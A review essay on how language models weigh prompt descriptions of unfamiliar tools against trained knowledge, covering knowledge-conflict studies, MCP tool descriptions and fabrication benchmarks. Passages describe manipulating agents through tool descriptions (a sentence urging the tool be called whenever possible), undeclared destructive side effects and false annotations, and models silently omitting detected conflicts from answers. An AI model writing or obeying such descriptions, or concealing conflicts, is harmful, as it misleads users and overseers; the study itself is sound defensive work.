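# How Far Language Models Trust Prompt Descriptions of Unfamiliar Technologies

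## What a model knows and what it is told

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, known as weights or parameters, which determine how it continues text. Many models now also work as agents, operating other software on a user's behalf to search files, fill in calendars or move money. They do this through tools, and new tools appear far faster than new models. An agent therefore often has to use a device, program or protocol that did not exist when developers trained its model, and it has only a description to work from. Experiments can measure how far models rely on such descriptions, but it is harder to determine how far they should, because the description may be wrong and the model usually has no second source.

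### Parametric knowledge, context and the cutoff

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights. A model asked only for the capital of France answers from this knowledge. The context is everything the model reads at the time of use, including the user's message, any accompanying documents, tool descriptions and the results those tools return. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) makes the same distinction between what a model learns in pre-training (the long first phase of training, on general text) and what it sees when it is running. Reading a context does not change the weights, so a model that needs a manual to use a tool will need it again in a new conversation.

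Contexts are now large enough to hold many manuals at once. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context limit of 1,050,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, so its knowledge gets older for as long as the model stays in service. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for a model that came out on 1 September 2026 and that Anthropic will not retire before September 2027. By then the model's knowledge of software will be at least fourteen months old.

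*LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for locating cutoffs from the outside, also notes that a model's actual cutoff is hard to determine, partly because developers add knowledge in several phases of training. Asking the model does not settle the date, because some models give an overly cautious one and also invent events from long after their training ended. A model's own answer about whether its training covered a particular tool is therefore probably weak evidence too.

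### Contradiction, novelty and resemblance

How a text affects a model depends on how it relates to what the model already knows. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, distinguish four relations, using the example of a model that knows the earth is round. The context can repeat that fact. It can supply a missing fact, such as that Z-man was born on earth, when the question is about the shape of Z-man's home planet. It can be irrelevant, such as that the earth orbits the sun. Or it can state that the earth is flat. Only this last relation is a knowledge conflict, in which the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge.

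A software example would be a prompt stating that Python's built-in sorting function puts the largest number first. It puts the smallest first, and any model trained on much code has learned this. Whether a sentence produces a conflict depends on the model as well as the sentence, so researchers have to test each model. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) uses a typical procedure. The researchers first asked a model questions without any documents, then kept only the questions for which a supplied document disagreed with the model's answer. Of 12,836 questions in one collection, they kept 54% for Llama2-7B and 39% for the larger Mixtral-8x7B. Since the larger model had fewer contradicted answers, some of those answers were presumably guesses.

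These experiments call for caution because the filter requires the model to already have an answer that the document can contradict. They therefore measure which of two answers the model prefers. A model reading about a tool it did not encounter in training has no competing answer. It may well trust the description more readily, but that needs separate evidence. Conflicts between a model's knowledge and a document may also be less common in practice than the attention to them suggests. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that they were rare in the real documents her group retrieved for fact-checking, and that artificial test sets had made them seem more important than they were.

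Context can change how a model uses its own knowledge even when the two do not conflict. Cheng and colleagues asked models questions about made-up organisms and gave them a context that supplied a missing piece of information but not the whole answer. Llama 3.1-70B answered "unknown" in 24% of cases without the context and 63% with it, apparently because it looked for the whole answer in the text and stopped using what it knew. OpenAI's o1 went from 66% to 46%, so the effect is not universal even among models of the same year.

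When a prompt describes a tool that is new to the model, the model has no parametric knowledge of that tool, and two incompatible descriptions of it might look equally plausible. The model still has general knowledge about files, what compression does and roughly what compression programs can achieve. A claim that a new tool shrinks every file to a single byte without losing any data contradicts that general knowledge, but most false descriptions are less extreme and contradict nothing the model has learned.

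Models can have more trouble with a new item when it resembles something familiar. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave two small open models lists of tools that always included a correct one. They then swapped the correct tool for an equivalent with another name. Wrong choices rose from 23% to 50% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 19% to 48% in Qwen-3.5-9B. To find out why, they removed the tool list and sampled each request ten times from six models. On average, between 61% and 78% of the samples named the same tool. The models evidently expect a tool for a given job to have a particular name, and when the list did not match that expectation, stronger expectations went with more errors. This habit interfered even though nothing in the prompts contradicted a fact.

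Models can reasonably rely on names, because a good name tells them something about the tool. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced informative tool names with "func" and a number, and performance fell on every dataset tested, slightly on one and severely on two. But a name can mislead a model if it suggests something other than what it labels.

The description of a software update can partly resemble and partly conflict with what a model learned in training. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries (collections of ready-made functions), all released after the training cutoffs of the eleven models they tested. They put the new documentation in the prompt and asked for a working example. The models at least partly used the documented change in about 97% of cases when the function was entirely new, and in 87% when an existing function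 had changed, often in a single input. Of the examples that used the change, 64% ran for new functions and 58% for altered ones, but this second gap nearly disappears without CodeLlama-13B, which managed only 14% on altered functions. The models were also old and mostly small. Still, the gap in how often models used the change remains without CodeLlama-13B, and it suggests that models have more trouble following a description of a partly familiar function than of an unknown one.

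Ashik and colleagues classify these cases as conflicts. That is disputable, because what the model learned about the old release is still true of that release and doesn't contradict the new facts. But the difficulty is real in practice, and Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a sign of it in *NovelAPIBench*. They gave a coding model examples of a function in use, then added an explicit statement of its name and inputs. For new functions, this raised the share of tasks solved only from 68.5% to 69%. For functions whose inputs had changed, it raised the share from 61% to 71%. When a model has already learned one version of a function, examples alone may not show it what has changed.

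### How a tool description reaches a model

Many agents now receive their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools and their descriptions to AI agents. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Two programs, a client and a server, connect the model to the tool. The client is part of the application in which the model runs. The server offers the tools and may belong to a company or a stranger.

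Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the current specification, describes the exchange. The client first requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry in the list has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, a formal statement of the inputs the tool takes. In the specification's example, the name is "get_weather", the description is "Get current weather information for a location", and the one input is a city name or zip code. The client places these entries in the model's context, next to the user's request. The model then picks the tool that seems to fit and writes out the inputs, such as "New York". The client passes the call to the server, which runs its code and returns a short text (72°F, partly cloudy). The client adds this text to the model's context.

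The code never enters the context. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a visibility gap. They use "tool description" for the name, the input schema and the plain-language text together, since those are what the model can see, and the term has that meaning from here on. An agent with access to the server's source files could read them, but MCP does not supply them and has no built-in check that a description matches the code behind it.

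When models have so little information, small changes in wording have large effects. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) gave models a choice between identical tools, but added a sentence to some of the descriptions saying that the tool was the most effective function and should be called whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the tools with the extra sentence more than seven times as often as the others.

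MCP does let a server describe a tool's risks through annotations, which can mark the tool as read-only or destructive, for example. Model Context Protocol (2026) states in a blog post that these annotations are hints, and that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive. These rules apply to the client, which may respond with a confirmation prompt, but they do not change what the model reads. The specification also recommends that a human be able to refuse any call, though in most cases that person will have seen only the description the model saw.

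The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a good example of a familiar technology that has changed. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the version of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake between client and server. GPT-6 Astra's training data ends three months before that date. A developer who asks it for a new MCP client without supplying the current specification will quite possibly get one that uses the old handshake.

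### An invented example: tidewell

It helps to have one simple case to return to. Imagine a tool named "tidewell", which does not exist. A server offers it to an agent that looks after a company's computers, with this entry in the list:

```json
{
  "name": "tidewell",
  "description": "Compresses log files older than 30 days.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "folder": { "type": "string" }
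    },
    "required": ["folder"]
  }
}
```

Log files are records that programs keep of what they do. They accumulate, and compressing the old ones is routine maintenance. The name of an unfamiliar technology for this task gives a model almost no information, so the model has to rely on the description.

In version A the description is true. The code finds log files older than 30 days, writes compressed copies and stops.

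In version B the code also deletes the originals, which the description does not mention. This is an undeclared side effect, a change a tool makes to its surroundings that its description leaves out. It need not be malicious. The common compression program gzip removes the original by default, and a developer used to that behavior could write version B without thinking to mention the deletion. But it would be a problem for a company that has to keep its original logs untouched for an audit. Shi and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with a weather tool that also stores each city the user asks about and reports the query to an analytics service. They found some kind of mismatch between description and code in 9.93% of the MCP tools they examined. The entry the model reads in version B is identical to the one in version A, and its parametric knowledge contains no fact about tidewell that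 could warn of the deletion, though a model familiar with gzip might ask what happens to the originals.

In version C the tool is exactly as described, but the agent also reads a document, perhaps an old page in the company's files, that calls tidewell destructive. If the agent believes the document, it leaves a harmless job undone. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the usual name, inter-context conflict, for a contradiction between two parts of the context, and distinguishes it from a conflict between context and parametric knowledge. The model learned nothing about tidewell in training that would show which text is right, so it has to decide on other grounds, such as who wrote each text and when, if it can tell.

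### Why a model has to rely on descriptions at all

A model would lose a lot of useful information if it disbelieved whatever it read about unfamiliar tools, a policy that version B might suggest to a cautious reader. Liu and colleagues compared older and newer releases of 21 Python libraries, picked out functions that were new or altered, and kept the programming tasks that a given model failed three times out of three without documentation. On 348 such tasks, the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 0.3% unaided and 71.3% with the documentation in the prompt. The first figure is low because the researchers had selected tasks the model could not do. The second is more informative, because it shows that a page or so of text could supply most of what the model lacked.

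The model still needed that text after more training. Liu and colleagues trained the same model further on other new functions, using two methods. It became better at using documentation, solving 83% of the tasks after one method and 85% after the other, but without documentation it still solved no more than 2.3%. The material they supplied came from the libraries' own code and documentation, so the model was always right to believe it, and the experiment cannot show how much harm the same readiness to believe does when a description is false.

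Models can't realistically be retrained for each new tool. *LLMLagBench* describes major updates as rare, because they are impractical for large models and can damage what a model already knows. A model that did not trust prompt descriptions at all therefore could not use any tool newer than its training data.

The MCP specification assumes that models rely on what they are told about a tool. It discusses a shopping tool whose baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity, and advises the developer to put the time limit in the tool's description so that the model can see it when deciding whether to open a basket. Otherwise, the model could learn about the limit only by running into it and reading the error message.

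## When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

Suppose a prompt includes the claim that gzip keeps the original file, but the model has probably learned the opposite. Researchers have studied such conflicts since at least 2021, mostly with trivia questions. They usually report some version of the context-following rate, the share of conflict cases in which the model's answer matches the context. Published rates range from almost zero to almost 100%. Much of this spread comes from how the researchers wrote the false texts and what they asked the model to do with them, so a rate is hard to interpret without the details of the experiment.

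### Two early results that seemed to disagree

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

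They mainly tested T5, a tiny model by current standards, after training it further on question answering. It kept the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on one set of questions, and up to 75% after training on another. Many of its other answers matched neither version of the passage. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, summarises the result as models ignoring the document about 47% of the time, but the original figures vary too much with the data for any single number to describe them well.

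Longpre and colleagues wanted a system that answers from the document, so they considered it a fault when a model kept its learned answer instead. They largely corrected this by adding training examples with swapped answers. Among answers that matched either version of the passage, the share that matched the original fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions from the training set. T5 also relied more on passages if the passages in its training had always contained the answer. How much a model relies on the text it is given therefore depends partly on its training.

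Larger versions of T5 kept the original answer more often. On questions like those in training, the share of answers kept rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. But when the answer had not appeared in T5's question-answering training, the share was only 1.5%, even before the corrective training. This was an early hint that a model mostly follows the text when it has learned little about the question.

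Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got nearly the opposite result in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They suspected that models could detect a swapped name because the rest of the passage still fit the original. For example, a passage might call London the capital of the USA and then mention the Washington Monument.

So the researchers had ChatGPT write passages from scratch. They first asked a model a question without documents and had it write out the background to its answer. They then changed the answer and told ChatGPT to make up evidence for the new one. One passage calls Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites a royal palace there and the government's website. The researchers dropped any passage that did not support its answer, and any question on which the model changed its answer when given its own background text. They put the remaining questions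 to the model as multiple choice, with "uncertain" as an option.

When ChatGPT was given only passages that contradicted its own answer, it kept that answer in 3.7% of the cases where it chose between the two. It followed the passages in the rest, which matches the 96% that Jeripity Venkata quotes for the study. The other seven models kept their answers in 1.7% to 15.8% of cases. These figures are for PopQA, a collection of short factual questions about people, places and works. The range was wider on yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning, where one small model, Vicuna-7B, kept its answer 45% of the time.

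The way the researchers made the false text evidently mattered a great deal. Xie and colleagues also gave their own models passages with swapped names, and the models mostly kept their trained answers. This largely rules out the possibility that the two papers' results differed because ChatGPT is a very different system from T5. Following the text was not always a mistake, since ChatGPT had answered only 45% of the PopQA questions correctly on its own, so some of the contradicting passages were corrections.

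Models also kept their answers more often when a second passage supported them. When Xie and colleagues added a passage supporting the model's answer to one contradicting it, ChatGPT kept its answer 43% of the time and GPT-4 did so 65% of the time. For some models, the order of the passages made a large difference. Llama2-7B kept its answer in 33% of cases when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came second.

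### Small errors get through more easily

Besides coherence, false texts differ in how far they depart from what the model expects. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied this departure by measured amounts in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then changed the answer in the document, for instance by multiplying a number by anything from 0.1 to 10.

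One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the source document gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document and 30 mg with it. When the document was altered to give 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when it was altered to give 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg. Across the data, models followed a document less often the further its answer was from their own, and less often the higher the probability they had given to their own answer.

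When the model was right and the document wrong, the six models followed the document between 31% (Claude Opus) and 63% (GPT-3.5) of the time, with GPT-4o at 61%. In the reverse case, they followed it between 79% and 90% of the time. They could tell good documents from bad ones to some extent, mostly when the bad ones were far off. This is not encouraging for technical descriptions, because a wrong default setting or a limit that is off by half looks reasonable. Slight changes in a conflict can also switch which parts of the network promote the prompt and which promote memory, according to earlier research that *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews.

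Newer models have the same weakness. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 86 advanced questions in psychology, economics and health. Without a document, every model answered each question correctly at least 80% of the time. When given a false document that contradicted what they knew, the models picked its answer in most cases on a multiple-choice test, though GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 did so less often than the others. Across these questions and two older test sets, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict.

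Luo and colleagues also embedded the false documents in ordinary writing tasks, such as drafting a leaflet or updating a blog. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents and about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The plausibility scores came from the models, so an expert might rate the documents differently. In the multiple-choice test, Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned the conflict considerably more often in its reasoning than in its answer, so a user who sees only the answer may not learn of it.

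### A lone statement against a committed answer

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies of knowledge conflict disagree because they put models in different situations but compare the rates as if the situations were the same. To test this, the study asks five models 450 PopQA questions, split equally among obscure, moderately known and famous subjects, as measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. Each question comes with a wrong answer of the right type, such as another film director, stated in one flat sentence ("The director of Supercock is David Nutter").

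Each model first answered the question by itself. It then got the false sentence followed by the question. In another version, the prompt also reminded the model of its earlier answer ("You said ..."). The last version was a two-turn conversation with the model's own answer as its previous reply. The user then presented the false sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed. These rounds took 8,970 calls to the models, and a later test of instructions took another 1,000. The table gives the share of questions on which each model followed the false sentence.

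| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer, all questions | Obscure | Moderately known | Famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |

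The false sentences in the first column offer no evidence. Yet they worked about as well on newer models as the passages Xie and colleagues described as coherent and convincing did on older ones. The main requirement may be that the text contains nothing, like the Washington Monument, that points back to the true answer.

A reminder of the earlier answer barely affected GPT-5.5, which still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. Only the two-turn conversation brought that down, to 84.0%. Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that a model's own words in its own turn compete with the false sentence, whereas the model treats a reminder as more text from the user. That may be right, but the two-turn version was also the only one that told the model that a new source disagreed, which could itself have made the model more careful. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

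The study's main statistical result is that models are less likely to follow a false sentence about a famous subject than about an obscure one. The study uses logistic regression to model the odds of following, which are the chance that the model follows the false sentence divided by the chance that it keeps its own answer. For Claude, the coefficient on the logarithm of page views is −0.39, so each additional unit of log page views multiplies these odds by 0.68 (e^−0.39). With natural logarithms, one unit means about 2.7 times as many page views.

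Multiplying the odds by 0.68 for each natural-log unit of monthly views roughly reproduces the rates in the table. The obscure subjects had 27 to 373 views a month and the famous ones 2,893 to 492,490. The midpoints of these ranges on a log scale are about 100 and 38,000, which are 5.9 units apart. Claude's odds on obscure subjects were about 20 to 1 (95.3% against 4.7%), so the predicted odds on famous subjects are about 2 to 1, or 67%. The reported rate is 71.7%. For moderately known subjects, the same method predicts 89%, and the reported rate is 88.0%.

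The check works about as well for GPT-5.5 but badly for Llama. It predicts 28% for Llama on famous subjects, compared with the 53.8% the study reports. Some of that error may come from the crude midpoints, since most of the famous subjects probably lie near the lower end of their range. Gemini has the largest coefficient, −0.50, but its rate hardly changes between obscure and famous subjects. Jeripity Venkata calls the Gemini result suggestive but not robust, because it loses significance once the analysis treats hedged answers as a separate outcome. It is safer to say that fame clearly mattered for four of the five models.

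The study has a single author, and most of its questions are about who made which film or book. Its contexts are one sentence long, shorter than most tool descriptions and much shorter than a manual. The models' own answers were also often wrong. GPT-5.5 got 62% of the questions right without help and DeepSeek 40%, so a model that kept its answer was not necessarily correct, and on obscure subjects that answer may have been only a guess. In the version with the reminder, Llama followed the false sentence on 57% of the questions it had answered correctly and 83% of those it had got wrong. The other four models showed no significant difference.

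### What the task asks for

The instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's study, which tested two prompts on 100 of the questions. One told the models to answer only from the document and ignore prior knowledge, and all five followed the false sentence in essentially every case. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told the models to use their own knowledge. Under this prompt, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%, but Llama still followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek 71%. Gemini had followed almost every false sentence in the earlier rounds, so it evidently could reject them but did not do so by default.

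In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) studied the effect of the task more thoroughly, using longer passages and five kinds of task. They first established what each of six models believed by asking each question in several wordings and keeping only consistent answers. For each belief, they prepared a passage that agreed with it, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. A model might believe, for example, that boulders made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. A plausible alternative is that Mars's gravity made them, and the absurd passage attributed them to an alien dance party.

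Contradictions made little difference when models had to copy a sentence from the passage, but when they had to answer from the passage alone, every model did worse if it contradicted what the model had learned. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned, despite the explicit instruction to rely on the text.

When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, the passage still influenced its answers. It repeated its earlier answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage was absurd, and only 33.7% when the passage was plausible but contradicted the answer.

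This is hard to reconcile with the 6% for GPT-5.5 under a very similar instruction. The models differ, and Jeripity Venkata's prompt explicitly warned of errors in the document. Sun and colleagues also took their questions from collections that allow more than one acceptable answer, so a good passage may have given GPT-5.2 a fair reason to reconsider. When they varied the strength of the instruction, the scores changed but the order of the three kinds of passage stayed the same. The 6% is not enough to conclude that one line in a prompt protects a model against a well-written false document.

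One task in Sun and colleagues' study required models to report both their own answer and the passage's. In 32% of the errors on this task, the models gave only the passage's answer. That share rose to 46% when the researchers repeated the passage several times, although the repetition added no new information. An agent that reads the same claim about a tool in several copied documents could be influenced in the same way.

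As with copying, the effect is small when the model only has to put supplied data into words. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tests this with true, false and invented facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. With Kimi K3 as judge, texts from false data scored 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts from true data. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge, the gap was three to four times as large.

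Models used as judges have the same difficulty with false text as the models they grade. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends motor oil for a toothache. One model reported this advice faithfully, as its task required, but GPT-4o marked the answer as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Some published context-following rates may therefore be too low because judge models marked faithful answers as errors.

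### When a familiar function is gone

If a prompt says that a function no longer exists, the model has to combine that fact with what it learned in training to write the program another way. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Developers call a function deprecated when they discourage its use, often before removing it.

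The researchers had each model solve a set of Python exercises and noted which functions and operators its programs used. They then gave it each exercise again with an added sentence saying that one of these functions was deprecated and could no longer be called. Some prompts attributed the change to the latest version of Python, and others asked the model to imagine a language that was like Python except for this change. A program counted as following the prompt if it avoided the function.

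Most programs used the removed function anyway. The 8-billion-parameter model did so in 83% of cases, the 3-billion model in 84% and the smallest in 95%. When an operator such as the plus sign was removed, even the 8-billion model still used it 89% of the time.

In another version, the prompt named a replacement that worked exactly the same way. The 8-billion-parameter model switched fully to the replacement in 26% of cases and kept the old function in 52%. In 14% it used both functions in the same program, and none of those programs were correct. Of the programs that dropped the old function, 81% were correct when the prompt offered no replacement, but only 55% when it did. Bae and colleagues conclude that naming a replacement may hurt, which is odd because it would help a human programmer.

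The same models' answers to trivia questions make it doubtful that the 83% reflects distrust of the prompt. When the prompt stated a false capital city, the 1-billion-parameter model accepted it 48% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 0.5%. For Olympic gold medallists, which are less well known, the rates were 100% and 77%. The larger model therefore followed the prompt less than the smaller one on trivia but more on code. If distrust explained both results, we would expect size to have the same effect on both. A simpler explanation is that the small models often failed to keep track of the notice or find another solution. Disbelief may also have contributed, since the notices were untrue and Python is unlikely to drop its plus sign.

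Bae and colleagues' results also look very different from those of Ashik and colleagues, whose models usually made some use of a documented change when the prompt asked for an example of the changed function. In Bae and colleagues' experiment, the notice concerned a detail of a task that was about something else. Agents working on large programs often face a similar situation, where the context includes a relevant change but the request doesn't mention it. Current coding models are far stronger than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and may handle this much better, but the experiment doesn't include any.

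### Whether models consider that a fact may have changed

A notice that a function has been removed differs from a false capital because what the model learned was once true, and the prompt may be more recent. A sensible reader would also accept a new employer for someone more readily than a new birthplace, since only the employer can change. Bae and colleagues worded their false capitals as news, saying for instance that a city had just become the capital. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's acceptance only from 0.5% to 2.4%.

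In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested eight openly available models, all but one with a knowledge cutoff before 2025. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to collect 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, such as which team an athlete plays for, and a similar number that do not change, such as birthplaces. The models were given a short text with the new, correct answer for each changed fact and a false answer for each stable one. The prompt asked the model to evaluate the text critically and decide whether to use it or its own memory.

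A model that considers whether a fact can change should accept that the baseball player Juan Soto has joined the New York Mets and reject the claim that he was born in Havana. Most of the models accepted both kinds of claim. Qwen-3-8B gave the correct new answer for 80.5% of the changed facts and the false answer for 87.2% of the stable ones. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, resisted false claims more often, but it still gave the false answer for 57.8% of the stable facts and accepted only 63.7% of the true updates. Ignorance could explain some of this, since GPT-OSS-120B knew only 57% of the stable facts when given no text, but Wallat and colleagues found that prior knowledge of the answer made little difference to how readily a model accepted the text.

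Six of the models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers could look for where that reasoning failed. They used another model to label 1,000 reasoning texts for each kind of fact. When the prompt contradicted a stable fact, Qwen-3-8B's reasoning identified the conflict in only 17% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning identified it in 42%, and in 79% it addressed whether the fact was the kind that changes. But its written reasoning used that judgment to decide on the answer in only 3.5% of cases.

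Wallat and colleagues then told the models the current date and their cutoff, and asked them to pay special attention to whether the answer could change. GPT-OSS-120B's correct answers on changed facts rose from 63.7% to 74.5%, and those of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B rose from 51.5% to 71.6%. The paper calls these increases slight, which understates the smaller model's gain of twenty points, though other models gained less or nothing. The instruction did not make either GPT-OSS model better at rejecting false claims about stable facts. False answers on those facts stayed at about 58% for the larger model and rose from 59% to 63% for the smaller one.

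Dating the text after the training cutoff also failed to make GPT-OSS-120B reason about change more often. It did so in 20% of cases when the prompt dated the text to 2025, compared with 28% when the prompt gave no date and 36% when it gave 2023. This was unexpected because a model has good reason to think that a text from after its cutoff reports a change.

Even a model that reasons perfectly about which facts can change can't tell from that reasoning alone whether a reported change happened. Soto could have joined the Chicago White Sox as easily as the Mets, so a false report of a transfer can be as plausible as a true one. The problem is especially serious for software, because almost anything about a program, including its defaults, can change in the next release. If a prompt says that the latest gzip keeps the original file, the model can conclude only that this is possible. To check,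 it would need other evidence, such as the release notes or a trial run on a disposable file.

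## When the model has never met the technology

A model can compare a false claim about gzip with facts from its training, but it has no such facts about a tool like tidewell. The evidence is mixed on how readily models accept what they are told about subjects they have never encountered. They follow false sentences about obscure films more often than about famous ones. They invent details to fill some gaps and go along with some false claims that a user slips into a conversation, but they also reject true accounts of recent events.

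### What is left to judge by

Suppose a prompt describes a fictional kettle, the Ostrel, that plugs into an ordinary household socket and boils a litre of tap water in ten seconds. A model can check this claim without having learned anything about the Ostrel. Heating a litre of water from 20°C to 100°C takes about 335 kilojoules. Doing that in ten seconds requires 33.5 kilowatts, and a European socket supplies about 3. The claim is wrong by a factor of eleven, unless the kettle stores heat beforehand, as boiling-water taps do, in which case the description leaves out something important.

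The description also includes the claim that holding the power button for five seconds starts a cleaning cycle. That may be true, but a long press could instead turn off the protection against boiling dry. A designer could have chosen either, so reasoning about kettles can't settle which is right. Much of any manual consists of arbitrary choices like this, such as what a button does, which unit a setting uses or what happens to the old file. Whether tidewell deletes the original logs is also an arbitrary choice.

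General knowledge still makes some of these claims more likely than others. Long presses often reset or clean a device, so the claim about the Ostrel sounds right. But a false description, whether mistaken or deliberate, will probably sound right too, and a wrong manual can be perfectly consistent. Some true claims also sound wrong. A heater that gives out three units of heat for each unit of electricity seems to break the laws of physics, but heat pumps routinely do this by moving heat in from outside.

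A name can help a little. Jung and Gonen (2026) made up thousands of terms for a test called *PHANTOMBENCH*. One is "levamisole dermatitis", which a reader would guess is a rash caused by the drug levamisole, since dermatitis is a skin inflammation. "Clutterine", another of their terms, suggests a medicine but not what it treats, and "Ostrel" suggests nothing.

The source of a claim would often be the best guide to whether to trust it, but a model usually has only the text, and anyone can invoke an authority in text. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed, most of them false or misleading. About 65% of the claims appealed to authority in some way.

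Guo and colleagues also tested how well a model judges claims when it has so little information. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 280 claims about events after its training cutoff, on a scale from 1 (not believable) to 7. Forty were true, and GPT-4o had made up the other 240. On average, the true claims scored 0.77 points higher than the false ones. They scored 1.27 points above the false claims on which the model reported some general knowledge of the topic, but only 0.28 points above those on which it reported no factual basis. The claims were about news, and the model rated them in the role of various American adults, so the figures may not apply to claims about machines. Still, the model's ability to tell true from false apparently came mostly from general knowledge and little from how the claims were written.

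The wording did contain clues that the model had not used. When Guo and colleagues briefed it on persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear, and added that a persuasive style does not make a claim false, the gap for claims with no factual basis rose from 0.28 to 1.66 points. The same briefing probably wouldn't help with tidewell. "Compresses log files older than 30 days" doesn't appeal to fear, and it is misleading in version B because a sentence about deletion is missing.

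### Inventing what the prompt leaves out

A model has to detect that a subject is unfamiliar before it can treat it with care. *PHANTOMBENCH* tests this with more than 60,000 invented terms and entities. Jung and Gonen made them by recombining parts of existing names from medicine, science, law and public events, then discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

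Some of the prompts leave open whether the thing exists ("Is there anything called 'X'?"), while others assume it does ("What does 'X' mean?"). None describes it. A model does well if it abstains, for instance by saying that it doesn't recognise the term, and any other answer counts as a fabrication.

Six small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) answered questions about the whole collection. They fabricated in 16.2% of cases when the prompt asked whether the thing exists and in 33.4% when it asked what the thing means. Fabrication rates differed much more between models than between these two prompts. Across all prompts, Llama 3.1-8B fabricated 7.3% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B 9.1%, compared with 33.9% for Mistral-7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3-12B. The low rates may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer, because the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain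 more on common, real ones.

Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, most of them on smaller subsets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted invented terms as real in only 2.8% of cases, but it explained what such terms mean in 35%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, with medium reasoning, the figures were 2.4% and 41%. These models could evidently identify most of the terms as suspect, but they often explained them anyway when the question assumed they were real.

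Larger models were not reliably better. Within the Qwen 3 family, models generally improved up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version did worse. Specialist training also had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma 3-4B fabricated 47% of the time on medical terms, against 90% for the general version, while a legal version of Mistral-7B fabricated more often on legal terms than the general version, 90% against 64%. Today's leading models are much stronger than any of these, and Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often abstain after a web search finds nothing, a cue that an agent without web access doesn't get.

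If a model's training data contains neither a tool released last month nor a made-up one, the model has no obvious way to tell which is real. Jung and Gonen offer some support for this. Across models and prompts, abstention rates on invented names correlated strongly with those on rare real names (0.755) and only weakly with those on common ones (0.322).

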